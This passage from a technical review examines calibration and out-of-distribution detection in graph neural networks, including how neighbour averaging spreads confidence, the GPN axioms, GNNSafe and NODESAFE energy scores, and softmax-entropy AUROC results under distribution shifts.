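Bahi tested this kind of shift by rewiring a growing share of the edges in five real graphs. The ECE on minesweeper rose from 0.07 to 0.14 with 75% of the edges rewired, but it changed little on questions and tolokers. A single temperature fitted on target labels brought the ECE to 0.03 or less on all five graphs.

Bahi attributes the difference to class imbalance. When classes have unequal shares p₁ to p_K, a random link joins two nodes of the same class with probability Σₖ pₖ². This probability replaces 1/K in the formula for h′. With shares of 97% and 3%, it is 0.94, so rewiring can leave homophily high or even raise it.

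This argument makes sense for a very unbalanced graph, but it does not explain minesweeper. That graph is a grid of squares modelled on the computer game, with mines placed at random on a fifth of them. Two random squares have the same class with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which equals the graph's homophily. Rewiring should therefore leave homophily unchanged on average, yet the ECE doubled on this graph.

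The features offer a better explanation. Each square's features count the mines around it, so a mine raises the counts on the squares next to it, and a network can use those counts to find the mine. Random links break this pattern. The CSBM has no such pattern, because each node's features depend only on its own class. Homophily alone therefore can't predict how much damage false links will do, because that depends on whether the neighbours' features still carry the information the network learned to use.

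The edge perturbations of Tae and colleagues, which raised the ECE only slightly on Cora, also had mixed effects. With a single refitted temperature, changing edges at a rate of 50% raised the ECE from 1.5% to 2.4% on Coauthor CS but lowered it from 12.6% to 3.3% on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages with low homophily. Tae and colleagues suggest that random edges dilute the heterophilous structure that made calibration hard. But the ECE also falls if accuracy drops towards chance and the refitted temperature lowers confidence to match, so a lower ECE does not mean that the predictions became more useful. The ECE was similarly low on Friendster, where most predictions were close to guesses.

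Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Confidence Trap* that deliberately chosen edge changes can raise or lower a node's confidence without changing its predicted label, so random changes are not the worst case.

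## How unfamiliar nodes take on their neighbours' certainty

When only a few nodes are unfamiliar, averaging over neighbours can make them hard to distinguish from familiar ones. It can also change the predictions for familiar nodes whose own features are intact.

### Five nodes with equal weights

For example, a two-class network might average over a node and its four neighbours with equal weights. Each node contributes a margin, which is the class +1 logit minus the class −1 logit computed from its own features alone. Familiar nodes of class +1 each contribute a margin of 3, which would give 95% confidence on its own.

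Suppose the middle node is a paper full of words that never occurred in training, so its own margin is 0. The network would be 50% confident if it used only that paper's features. Averaging in its four neighbours, each with a margin of 3, gives (0 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.4, or 92% confidence. An ordinary node's confidence is only three percentage points higher, so a confidence threshold would probably miss the unfamiliar paper.

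Now suppose the middle node and three of its neighbours are familiar, but the fourth neighbour has corrupted features and a margin of −40. The average is (4 × 3 − 40)/5 = −5.6, and the network is over 99% confident in the wrong class. Any corrupted margin below −12 would change the prediction. If the corrupted node's own neighbours are all familiar, its average is also −5.6. The clean node and the corrupted one then have identical logits, so neither confidence nor energy can identify the corrupted node.

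A second round of averaging weakens the damage but spreads it further. If no two neighbours share a link, the corrupted neighbour's weight falls from 1/5 to 2/25. The clean node's average becomes −0.44, and the network is 61% confident in the wrong class. Nodes two steps from the corrupted one are now also affected. It has a weight of 1/25 in their averages, which lowers the network's confidence in their class from 95% to 78%. If 5% of all nodes are corrupted at random, about 19% of nodes have a corrupted neighbour and 56% have a corrupted node within two steps.

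This happens on real graphs. In *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) replaced the features of some nodes with noise and measured accuracy on the others. One of their networks, APPNP, makes a prediction from each node's own features and then averages the predictions over the graph. On CoraML, its accuracy on the intact nodes was 84% when the noise consisted of random zeros and ones, but 44% when it was Gaussian. On Amazon Photos, accuracy was 92% with zeros and ones and 40% with Gaussian noise. On ogbn-arxiv, the two accuracies were nearly the same, at 68% and 67%.

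### When borrowed certainty is justified

Whether 92% is too high for the strange paper depends on the homophily h. If the margins are calibrated, a neighbour with a margin of 3 belongs to class +1 with probability 0.953. At h = 0.8, the formula for a single neighbour in the previous section then gives the paper a 77% chance of belonging to class +1. With four independent neighbours the chance rises to 99%, so the network is underconfident. With the same four neighbours, the chance falls to 81% at h = 0.6 and to 50% at h = 0.5. A confidence of 92% is correct when h is about 0.66.

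The calculation assumes that the unfamiliar node got its links the same way familiar nodes did. This is true of a paper with unusual vocabulary and ordinary citations, but not of a spam account that has bought links to genuine users. A paper on a new subject has no chance of being labelled correctly. The network is 92% confident in all three cases. Neighbours can therefore provide good evidence about a node's label without providing any evidence that the node is familiar.

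### Axioms for uncertainty on a graph

Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, proposed three axioms for how uncertainty should behave on a homophilic graph. They compare what a model would predict from each node's features alone with what it predicts once the edges count:

- Without edges, a prediction should depend only on the node's own features, and uncertainty should be higher the more these differ from the training features.
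- A node that is epistemically more certain on its own should make its neighbours epistemically more certain.
- A node's aleatoric uncertainty should be higher if its neighbours' own predictions are aleatorically uncertain or conflict with one another.

Their model, GPN, provably obeys all three. It first maps each node's features to a short vector and estimates, for every class, how densely the training data fill the space around that vector. The density, multiplied by a fixed budget, serves as a pseudo-count β, as though the model had seen that many examples of the class resembling this node. GPN then averages the pseudo-counts over the graph with personalised PageRank weights π, which add up to one for each node:

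count for class c at node v = 1 + Σᵤ π(v,u) β_c(u)

A class's probability is its share of the total count. The entropy of these probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty, and a low total count means high epistemic uncertainty.

In the five-node example, suppose every familiar node has a pseudo-count of 100 for class +1 and the corrupted node, far from all the training data, has almost none. With equal weights, the clean node next to it ends up with 400/5 = 80. Its prediction stays correct because pseudo-counts can't be negative, so the corrupted neighbour can't cancel the evidence from the others. Averaging margins doesn't limit contamination in this way.

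Dilution remains, since the corrupted node also ends up with a total count of 80 even though its own features provide no evidence. This follows the axiom about epistemic certainty, under which certain neighbours should make a node more certain. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the total count should describe how much is known about the label or how familiar the node is.

### What a conflict between neighbours means

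*CUQ-GNN* (2024) points out that the axioms assume homophily and irreducible conflicts. A conflict is irreducible if combining two contradictory predictions can't resolve the contradiction. Damke and Hüllermeier dispute the second assumption.

Suppose one node has a pseudo-count of 100 for class +1 and none for class −1, and its neighbour has the reverse. GPN averages these to 50 for each class, or 51 with the added 1. Each class then has a probability of one half, and the total count is as high as before. Decomposing the uncertainty into entropies gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.69 and an epistemic uncertainty close to zero. GPN therefore treats the two classes as equally likely and that even split as well supported by evidence.

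Damke and Hüllermeier use linear opinion pooling, which averages the two distributions over probability vectors instead of the counts. The resulting distribution has two equally weighted peaks, one where the probability of class +1 is near 0.99 and one where it is near 0.01. Total uncertainty is still 0.69, but 0.64 is now epistemic and only 0.05 is aleatoric.

They choose between the two by asking whether more data would settle the conflict. In a molecule or a grid of pixels, a node has the same few neighbours no matter how much data is collected, so the conflict is aleatoric. In citation and social networks, nodes keep gaining links. Under the Barabási–Albert model, a standard model of such growth, a node's expected number of links doubles each time the graph becomes four times as large. If most new neighbours resemble the node, they will eventually outweigh the one that doesn't, so the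 conflict is epistemic.

The argument works when neighbours disagree by chance, but not when a node truly lies between two classes. A paper on the border of two fields will keep attracting links from both. A hundred neighbours on each side are strong evidence that its class is ambiguous, while one on each side is weak evidence of anything. Both methods use weights that add up to one, so an even split gives the same result with two neighbours as with two hundred.

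Meneghini and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both methods. They prove that in this family of models, which includes GPN and the pooled version, settings such as the regularisation weight determine how much epistemic uncertainty remains under the training objective, so it doesn't vanish as information grows. They also warn that a larger graph doesn't necessarily provide more data about the same process. It does so only if the model is projective, meaning that a small graph has the same distribution as a piece of the same size cut from a larger one, and many models of sparse graphs are not projective.

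The accuracy figures don't settle the dispute either. On CoraML with Gaussian noise, Damke and Hüllermeier report 82% accuracy on familiar nodes for their method and 18% for GPN. But two variants of GPN scored exactly 17.86%, which suggests that both gave every node the same label, perhaps because of a numerical failure. In a similar test, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues measured 81% for GPN (*Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, 2025).

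### GNNSafe: averaging the scores as well

GNNSafe, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, uses neighbours deliberately to detect unfamiliar nodes. It computes each node's energy score from the logits of an ordinary trained GNN and then averages the scores over the graph:

Eᵢ(k) = αEᵢ(k − 1) + (1 − α) · (average of Eⱼ(k − 1) over the neighbours j of node i)

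By default, α is 0.5 and the rule runs for two steps. A node counts as unfamiliar if its final energy is above a threshold. The method needs no further training and doesn't change any predicted label.

Wu and colleagues offer two guarantees. Their Proposition 1 says that gradient descent on the training loss will overall lower the energy of any familiar node. The word "overall" conceals a condition. If a small step of size η acts directly on the logits of a node whose correct class is y, it changes the energy by

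−η(p_y − Σₖ pₖ²)

The energy never rises when the correct class already has the highest probability, but it can otherwise. If the correct class has probability 0.1 and the only other class has 0.9, the bracket is 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72, so the energy rises. More importantly, the proposition doesn't compare familiar nodes with unfamiliar ones. The energy of unfamiliar nodes can fall during the same training because they share the network's weights, and, as explained earlier, it can fall without limit far from the data.

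According to Proposition 2, a node's energy moves towards its neighbours' average. This follows from taking a weighted average and holds for any score. Whether the change helps depends on which nodes are the neighbours.

To make the condition explicit, suppose that energies are normally distributed with the same spread among familiar and unfamiliar nodes, that the unfamiliar nodes' mean is one standard deviation higher, and that every node has four neighbours with independent energies. The table shows the result of one step with α = 0.5.

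| Neighbours from the node's own group | Gap between group averages | Spread within a group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

In this calculation, the rule never widens the gap between the averages for familiar and unfamiliar nodes, although Wu and colleagues say that it can amplify the gap between the two groups. It helps by reducing the noise within each group, and this outweighs the narrowing of the gap only when unfamiliar nodes mostly link to each other. In a real GNN the benefit is probably smaller, because message passing has already made neighbours' energies similar.

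### Where unfamiliar nodes cluster

Averaging the energies helped most in experiments designed so that unfamiliar nodes had edges only to each other. On Twitch, a set of social networks of streamers, Wu and colleagues trained on one network and used others as unfamiliar data. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.67. In their structure test on Cora, where the unfamiliar data was a separate, randomly generated graph, it raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.88. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* also reports its largest gains from averaging in these two tests, at 18 and 15 points. When the unfamiliar nodes were left-out classes of Cora, the AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.93, though the high starting value left little room for improvement.

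Clustering of unfamiliar nodes is not the same as homophily. Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested both kinds of case on CoraML, a homophilic graph. Nodes of a left-out class mostly link to each other there, and GNNSafe improved on the plain energy score, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.76. But when they gave randomly chosen nodes Gaussian features, those nodes mostly had familiar neighbours, and GNNSafe lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.72. (The plain score did well here, unlike in the earlier noise tests on a GCN, probably because this network normalises its hidden representations.)

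On heterophilic graphs, even the nodes of a left-out class may have mostly familiar neighbours. In the left-out-class tests in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, energy reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on the homophilic Coauthors graph, both with averaging (GNNSafe) and without it. On four of the other five graphs, GNNSafe scored 8 to 16 points below plain energy, and its lowest AUROC was 0.27. On the fifth it scored 18 points higher. *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise concludes that averaging may fail when edges between familiar and unfamiliar nodes dominate.

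Whether unfamiliar nodes form clusters depends on what makes them unfamiliar. *Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* criticises benchmarks that pick unfamiliar nodes at random and instead uses epidemic models, in which unfamiliarity spreads from newly unfamiliar nodes to their neighbours. A rumour or an infection might spread this way and form clusters, but faulty sensors might not.

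Some methods try to avoid averaging across the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar nodes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, describes one called EDBD, which gives an edge less weight when the energies at its two ends differ. But EDBD has to locate the boundary using the same energies that the averaging is supposed to improve, so an unfamiliar node with a misleadingly low energy will look like part of the familiar group.

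Too much averaging can also make detection worse. Wu and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 64 in a version of GNNSafe trained with extra unfamiliar data. The AUROC rose at first, then fell because after many steps all nodes in a connected part of the graph have similar scores.

### Extreme energies

An average is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose an unfamiliar node and three of its neighbours have an energy of −1, while familiar nodes have −3. The fourth neighbour is unfamiliar too, but its energy is −30. One GNNSafe step gives

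0.5 × (−1) + 0.125 × (−1 − 1 − 1 − 30) = −4.6

so the node now looks more familiar than the familiar ones. Its neighbours all belong to its own group, so clustering alone doesn't protect against this.

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for such extremes. Energy has no upper or lower limit, and the training loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to all of a node's logits changes its energy but not its probabilities. Their method, NODESAFE, adds two penalties to the training loss. One reduces the variation between nodes in the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of squared logits), and the other reduces the variation in the sum of the logits.

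The two detectors, GNNSafe and NODESAFE, are compared by the share of unfamiliar nodes they accept when their thresholds accept 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. In the structure test, the share fell from 73% with GNNSafe to 26% with NODESAFE on Cora, from 45% to 24% on PubMed, and from 75% to 58% on CiteSeer. For left-out classes on Cora, where GNNSafe already worked better, it only fell from 31% to 29%.

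The improvement is large, but the theory behind it needs a correction. Yang and colleagues state that if all logit vectors have length M, the negative energy with C classes lies between ln C − M/√C and ln C + M/√C. The lower limit is right, but the upper limit can fail when a classifier is confident and one logit is much larger than the rest. For example, with seven classes, one logit of 10 and six zeros, M is 10 and the negative energy is 10.0, well above the stated maximum of 5.7. A correct upper limit is ln C + M, so equal lengths do bound the energy, but less tightly.

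The penalty also can't guarantee equal lengths on new data. Without extra unfamiliar examples, it acts on the training nodes, and a ReLU network that satisfies it there can still produce arbitrarily large logits for inputs far from those nodes. NODESAFE makes extreme scores rarer on these benchmarks but does not rule them out.

### Why one layer may not be enough

GNNSafe and similar scores use only the logits, the network's last representation of a node. Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) argue that this discards useful information on heterophilic graphs. They start from mutual information, I(Y; Z), which measures how much knowing a representation Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y. In an ordinary network, each layer's only input is the previous layer's output, so by the data processing inequality, information about the label cannot increase from one layer to the next.

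In a GNN, each new layer also brings in nodes one step further away. Let Z(i) be a node's representation after layer i and Y its label. The inequality becomes an equality with two extra terms:

I(Y; Z(i+1)) = I(Y; Z(i)) − Δ₋ + Δ₊

Δ₊ is the information gained from nodes exactly i + 1 steps away, which is never negative. Δ₋ is the net loss of information about nodes already within reach. It can be negative, because neighbours' representations may still contain information that the node's own representation lost, and the node can recover it from them. Deeper layers can therefore contain either more or less information about the label than earlier ones.

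How much a new layer can add depends on how much its nodes repeat what is already known. Fuchsgruber and colleagues define information homophily as the information that the nodes i + 1 steps away share with the closer ones, minus the part of this shared information that has nothing to do with the label. They prove that

Δ₊ ≤ (information about Y in the nodes i + 1 steps away) − (information homophily)

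For example, suppose there are four equally common classes. A node's own features show whether it belongs to the first two classes or the last two, and its neighbours' features show which class in that pair it belongs to. Each source provides one bit about the label and they share no information, so the new layer can add a full bit. If the neighbours' features instead repeat the node's own bit, information homophily is one bit and the layer can add nothing.

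Ordinary heterophily doesn't always mean low information homophily. In a two-class graph where every neighbour belongs to the opposite class, the neighbours' features give the same information about a node's label as its own features do, except that they indicate the opposite class. Heterophily is stronger evidence of low information homophily in graphs with many classes, such as roman-empire, which has 18.

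The theorem also doesn't prove that using all layers helps detect unfamiliar nodes. It concerns information about the label Y, whereas detection requires knowing how common a node's features and neighbourhood are in the training data. A layer could keep everything relevant to the label and still lose what makes a node unusual. The case for using all layers therefore rests largely on experiments.

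For heterophilic graphs, Fuchsgruber and colleagues joined a node's representations from all layers into one long vector and measured its distance to the nearest such vectors in the data. Their method treats nodes far from all others as unfamiliar and does not average scores over neighbours. In the left-out-class test on roman-empire, it reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for plain energy and 0.65 for GNNSafe. On Amazon Ratings, another heterophilic graph, it reached 0.61, compared with 0.49 for plain energy and 0.48 for GNNSafe. On CoraML, their method and GNNSafe both reached 0.81.

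On the two heterophilic graphs, the joint vector detected left-out classes better than any single layer did, and better than the average of separate scores for each layer. On CoraML, the last layer alone did as well. The joint vector's advantage over averaged scores suggests that the combination of layers matters. A node's early and later representations can each look ordinary while the pair is rare, as when a paper with typical physics vocabulary has the citations of a typical biology paper.

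## How well softmax confidence separates unfamiliar nodes from familiar ones

Low softmax confidence is a good sign of some kinds of unfamiliarity but misleading for others, depending on whether the shift pulls the logits together or drives them apart. With the same kind of GCN on the citation graph CoraML, a node from a new class gets lower confidence than a familiar node about nine times in ten, while a node with Gaussian noise for features does so less than one time in three.

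Some studies use confidence as the score, and others use the entropy of all the class probabilities. The two scores rank nodes identically when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are more. For example, suppose there are seven classes. One node has a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, and another has 0.5 for one class and the rest spread evenly over the other six. Both nodes have a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.59.

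### A test with seven shifts

The most informative comparison comes from Fuchsgruber and colleagues, who expose the same kind of network to seven shifts on eight datasets:

- two left-out-class tests, which withhold either the last few classes in the dataset's own order or the classes with the lowest average homophily
- three kinds of feature noise, each applied to a random half of the nodes
- a homophily shift, in which the half of the nodes with the lowest homophily is unfamiliar
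- a centrality shift, in which nodes with low PageRank are unfamiliar

The test is inductive, and each result is an average over five random data splits and five sets of initial weights per split. The table gives the AUROC of a plain two-layer GCN's softmax entropy for four of the shifts on three graphs.

| Unfamiliar nodes | CoraML | Amazon Photo | Coauthor CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out classes (last in the dataset) | 0.897 | 0.746 | 0.897 |
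| Low homophily | 0.713 | 0.619 | 0.638 |
| Random binary features | 0.599 | 0.521 | 0.693 |
| Gaussian features | 0.317 | 0.442 | 0.347 |

Entropy has an AUROC of 0.317 for detecting noisy CoraML nodes, which means a random noisy node has lower entropy than a random clean one in about 68% of cases. The model is therefore usually more certain about the noisy node. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 0.683 but lower the AUROC for left-out classes from 0.897 to 0.103, so a user who doesn't know which shift to expect can't tell whether to reverse it.

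### New classes

Left-out classes are the easiest of the four shifts to detect on all three graphs, probably because papers on a new subject contain many words with untrained weights, which add little to the logits. On a homophilic graph, most of such a paper's neighbours belong to the same new class and also have small logits, so averaging over them keeps confidence low.

This would also explain the weaker result on Amazon Photo. A typical node has less than 2% of the possible words on CoraML and less than 1% on Coauthor CS, so there can be many words that only the new classes use. An Amazon product has about a third of all the features, and few of those can be new. The network labels 91.8% of the familiar products correctly, so the low figure isn't due to a poor classifier. But the explanation is still a conjecture, and the withheld products could instead resemble one of the familiar classes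 more closely than the withheld papers do. Deleting the unseen words and repeating the test would help to decide between these explanations.

### Noisy features

The Gaussian row matches the argument about rays, because this noise makes feature vectors much longer and the logits grow with them. But a reversal doesn't require extreme distances. In the earlier ten-neighbour example for Bahi's formula, noise with eight times the original variance gives an AUROC of 0.39.

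The test makes clean and noisy nodes harder to tell apart because half of all nodes are noisy, so most clean nodes have noisy neighbours. Under a plain average over a node and four neighbours, a clean node has on average two noisy inputs out of five and a noisy node has three. The AUROC therefore measures how well confidence separates nodes whose inputs are 40% noise from nodes whose inputs are 60% noise. On Amazon Photo, where a node has about 31 links, a clean node has about 15.5 noisy inputs out of 32 and a noisy node has about 16.5. That may be why both of its noise results are closer to 0.5 than those of the other two graphs.

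An alternative explanation is that the noise is relatively smaller on Amazon Photo. Size alone would predict a stronger reversal on Coauthor CS than on CoraML, because the noise makes an average row about 11 times as long on Coauthor CS and 7.6 times as long on CoraML. The reversal is slightly weaker on Coauthor CS (0.347 against 0.317), where nodes also have more links (about 9 against 5). Neighbours therefore seem to matter as well as size, but three graphs are too few to separate the two effects.

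Random binary features slightly raise entropy on CoraML instead of lowering it, and their size can't explain this, just as it can't explain the Brier scores. Each entry of this noise is a constant 0.5, shared by all noisy nodes, plus or minus 0.5 at random. The constant part may switch off many hidden units at once and so shrink the logits, but Fuchsgruber and colleagues did not examine this.

The accuracies reported with these results are identical for binary and Gaussian noise, at 75.8% on CoraML. This suggests that they were measured on familiar nodes before the noisy ones were added back, so they don't show how much damage the noise did.

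### Mixed neighbourhoods

For low-homophily nodes, the AUROC is between 0.62 and 0.71. This fits the earlier two-class example, in which a drop in homophily lowered confidence much less than accuracy. When homophily drops from 0.8 to 0.6 in that example, the error rate more than quadruples, but the AUROC is only 0.69.

This figure falls within the measured range, which is encouraging but not confirmation. The three graphs have 7 to 15 classes, their homophily gaps differ from the example's, and their low-homophily nodes may be unusual in other ways.

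### Popularity, distance and density

Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, leave the features and edges of each graph alone and change only which nodes the network trains on. They sort all nodes by a structural property and treat one half as familiar. Training nodes come from that half, and the most extreme 40% of all nodes form the unfamiliar test set. The three properties are:

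- **popularity**, measured by PageRank, with the least popular nodes as the unfamiliar ones
- **locality**, measured by personalised PageRank from the most popular node, with the nodes furthest from it as the unfamiliar ones
- **density**, measured by the local clustering coefficient, with the lowest values as the unfamiliar ones

A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. For a node with d neighbours and γ links among them, it is 2γ/(d(d − 1)).

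The table gives the AUROC of SE, the softmax entropy of a single three-layer GCN. In the last column, only the 10% of nodes with the lowest clustering coefficients count as unfamiliar.

| Graph | Links per node | Popularity | Locality | Density | Density, lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 3 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| PubMed | 4 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| CoraML | 5 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
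| Coauthor CS | 9 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Coauthor Physics | 14 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Amazon Photo | 31 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Amazon Computer | 36 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| OGB-Products | 51 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

Entropy detects unpopular nodes well, but much of the credit may belong to the GCN's weighting, which shrinks the logits of sparse nodes, as explained earlier. This effect is not limited to one layer. Let P = D⁻¹(A + I) be the plain average, where D again holds each node's count n of neighbours plus one. The GCN's matrix S is then D^(1/2) P D^(−1/2). A ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so in a network without constant terms the inner factors cancel, and the logits of a two-layer GCN are

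Z = D^(1/2) · P · ReLU( P D^(−1/2) X W₁ ) · W₂

The same cancellation occurs with any number of layers. A GCN is therefore a plain-averaging network that first divides each node's features by √n and finally multiplies each node's logits by √n. If a node with 20 links has a margin of 2 between two classes, a node with 5 links and the same averages has a margin of 2 × √(6/21), or 1.07. The first node's confidence is 88% and the second's is 74%, only because the second has fewer links.

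Fuchsgruber and colleagues object to popularity tests for this reason. They point out that symmetric weighting biases any signal towards well-connected nodes, so the results of such tests reflect the weighting and not the quality of the score. They also doubt that a node should have high uncertainty just because it has few links. The second objection goes too far, since an average over few neighbours is weaker evidence. But the first fits the table, because the square-root factor varies more in graphs where some nodes have hundreds of links, and the AUROC for popularity rises steadily with the average number of links up to Amazon Photo, then levels off.

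Softmax confidence can also separate unfamiliar nodes from familiar ones when accuracy barely differs between them. On OGB-Products, a large graph of products bought together, the AUROC is 0.89, but accuracy is only 2.9% lower, in relative terms, on the unpopular nodes than on the familiar ones. An alarm based on entropy would mostly flag nodes that the network labels almost as well as the rest.

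**Density** gives the opposite pattern. The AUROC is above 0.5 on the three sparsest graphs, close to 0.5 on Coauthor CS and below it on the other four. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute the poor results to standard GNNs being unable to count triangles, which form when two neighbours of a node are linked. That could explain an AUROC of 0.5 but not one of 0.36, which means that entropy tends to be lower on unfamiliar nodes than on familiar ones, when it should be higher.

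The composition of the unfamiliar group explains this better. As Bazhenov and colleagues observe, the group contains two opposite kinds of node. Nodes with a single link have a clustering coefficient of zero because they have no pair of neighbours. Hubs also have low coefficients, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of neighbours. A node with 5 neighbours and 4 links among them has a coefficient of 0.4, while a hub with 100 neighbours and 500 links among them has a coefficient of only about 0.1, despite having far more triangles. The square-root factor gives hubs large logits and low entropy. In dense graphs, hubs probably make up much of the unfamiliar group and pull the AUROC below 0.5, while in sparse citation graphs, nodes with one or two links dominate the group and raise the AUROC above 0.5.

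The last column supports this reading. When only the lowest tenth of nodes count as unfamiliar, those in a dense graph should mostly have coefficients at or near zero, and such nodes tend to have few links. The AUROC rises from 0.44 to 0.69 on Amazon Computer and from 0.36 to 0.68 on OGB-Products, although the networks are no better at counting triangles. On the citation graphs, the AUROC falls. Many nodes in these graphs have a coefficient of exactly zero, so some of those zero-coefficient nodes probably end up in the familiar group, which would blur the comparison. A direct test would compute the AUROC separately for hubs and for nodes with one link.

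The effect on accuracy is similarly mixed. On Amazon Computer, softmax confidence usually ranks the unfamiliar half as more certain, even though accuracy on it is 7.9% lower. This looks like overconfidence, but it could also arise if most of the high-confidence predictions are on hubs and most of the errors are on nodes with few connections.

**Locality** reduces accuracy the most, by 14% on average and 31% on Amazon Photo, and entropy detects the shift on all eight graphs. This could be partly because the locality split changes the mix of classes more than the other two do, so some distant nodes belong to classes that were rare in training and may behave partly like nodes of a left-out class. Distant nodes also tend to have fewer links, which could contribute. On OGB-Products, the locality and popularity results agree to within about 0.001 at every split size, which suggests that the two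 rules select nearly the same nodes there. When only the most distant tenth of nodes counts as unfamiliar, the training nodes cover most of each graph, the average loss of accuracy is just 1%, and the average AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.73.

Bazhenov and colleagues also tried an architecture with skip connections, two graph layers instead of three, and GraphSAGE layers in place of GCN layers. It was more accurate than the original on unfamiliar nodes in most graphs. But its entropy was worse at detecting these nodes on all seven graphs under the popularity shift, and on six under the locality shift, where it tied on the seventh. They conclude that a network that performs better under a shift makes the shift harder to detect.

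Their results under the density shift don't fit that conclusion well. Accuracy on the unfamiliar nodes improved on five graphs and fell on none, but detection also improved on four of the seven. Losing the square-root factor would explain all three results, since GraphSAGE layers usually take a plain average. Without the factor, entropy would lose its advantage on unpopular and distant nodes, and predictions for hubs would no longer look so certain. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

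### The benchmark figures of 2026

*What Information Matters?*, from May 2026, compares detection methods on seven benchmarks, with maximum softmax confidence as a baseline. It takes the softmax figures from earlier work by Wu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, whose test sets it also uses. The last column below shows the percentage of nodes in one group that the score misjudges when its threshold misjudges 5% of the other group. A random score would misjudge 95%.

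| Benchmark | AUROC of confidence | Misjudged at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.83 | 62% |
| CiteSeer | 0.78 | 69% |
| PubMed | 0.79 | 77% |
| Amazon Photo | 0.97 | 14% |
| Coauthor CS | 0.96 | 21% |
| Twitch | 0.34 | 97% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.64 | 91% |

Most of these figures look better than those in the seven-shift test, and an AUROC of 0.97 on Amazon Photo seems to contradict the 0.746 for left-out classes. But the tests differ. For the first five graphs, the figure is an average over several test sets, built by rewiring the edges, by interpolating between features or by leaving out classes. (On PubMed, the average appears to cover only the first two.)

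The first two constructions favour a softmax score. Interpolation blends the features of existing nodes, so an equal mix of two papers, each with a margin of 3 for a different one of the two classes, has a margin near zero and a confidence near 50%. Random edges mix neighbours of different classes, which also pulls their average towards the middle. Neither method makes the features larger, so the benchmarks leave out the kind of noise that reversed the ranking on CoraML. The unfamiliar nodes in these two tests also form a separate copy of the graph, so they can't contaminate the familiar nodes as they do in the seven-shift test.

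Tests that leave out a class can still leak information about it during training. Fuchsgruber and colleagues classify the tests of Wu and colleagues as transductive, which means that the withheld nodes are in the graph during training. Suppose a word occurs only in papers of the withheld class, and ten labelled papers cite such papers, five from physics and five from chemistry. Message passing carries the word into the representations of all ten. Since the word occurs equally often near both labels, training gives the network little reason to treat it as evidence for either. The word therefore keeps the network's confidence low when it is tested on the withheld papers. If the word had first appeared after deployment, the network would not have had this training.

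Leakage can also make a score look worse than it is. If nine of the ten labelled papers were from chemistry, the network would learn to treat the word as a sign of chemistry and would be confident about the new papers. So a transductive result may be too high or too low.

The figures are lowest on the two benchmarks with natural shifts. On ogbn-arxiv, where the unfamiliar papers are more recent, confidence detects them only slightly better than chance. The network labels just 54% of the familiar papers correctly, so its confidence is low on many of them. The recent papers also belong to the same subjects as the older ones, and many may hardly differ from them.

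On Twitch, where the unfamiliar nodes are streamers from other regions, the AUROC of 0.34 is nearly as low as the one for Gaussian noise on CoraML, so a reversal can occur without artificial noise. The cause is unknown, but the other regions may have noisier features or different numbers of links, either of which can enlarge the logits. Accuracy on this two-class task is only 69%, so a reasonably calibrated network would have modest confidence in the familiar nodes, and larger logits could push its confidence in the unfamiliar ones higher. Publishing the average confidence and number of links for each region would help narrow down the explanations.

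### Ranking ordinary errors

Softmax entropy is better at finding misclassified nodes, a task on which Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that aleatoric scores outperformed epistemic ones. This is plausible for a graph with few unfamiliar nodes, where most errors occur at nodes that lie between classes. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across classes, while an unfamiliarity score only measures how unusual the node is. For example, a paper on the border of two well-covered subjects can be familiar and still have an even chance of being mislabelled.

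Suppose a graph has 900 familiar nodes. The network labels 800 clear ones with 95% accuracy and 100 ambiguous ones with 50% accuracy, and its confidence in each group matches its accuracy. It makes 90 errors, 50 of them on ambiguous nodes. Entropy ranks errors above correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.75. A perfect novelty score gives all 900 nodes the same value, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

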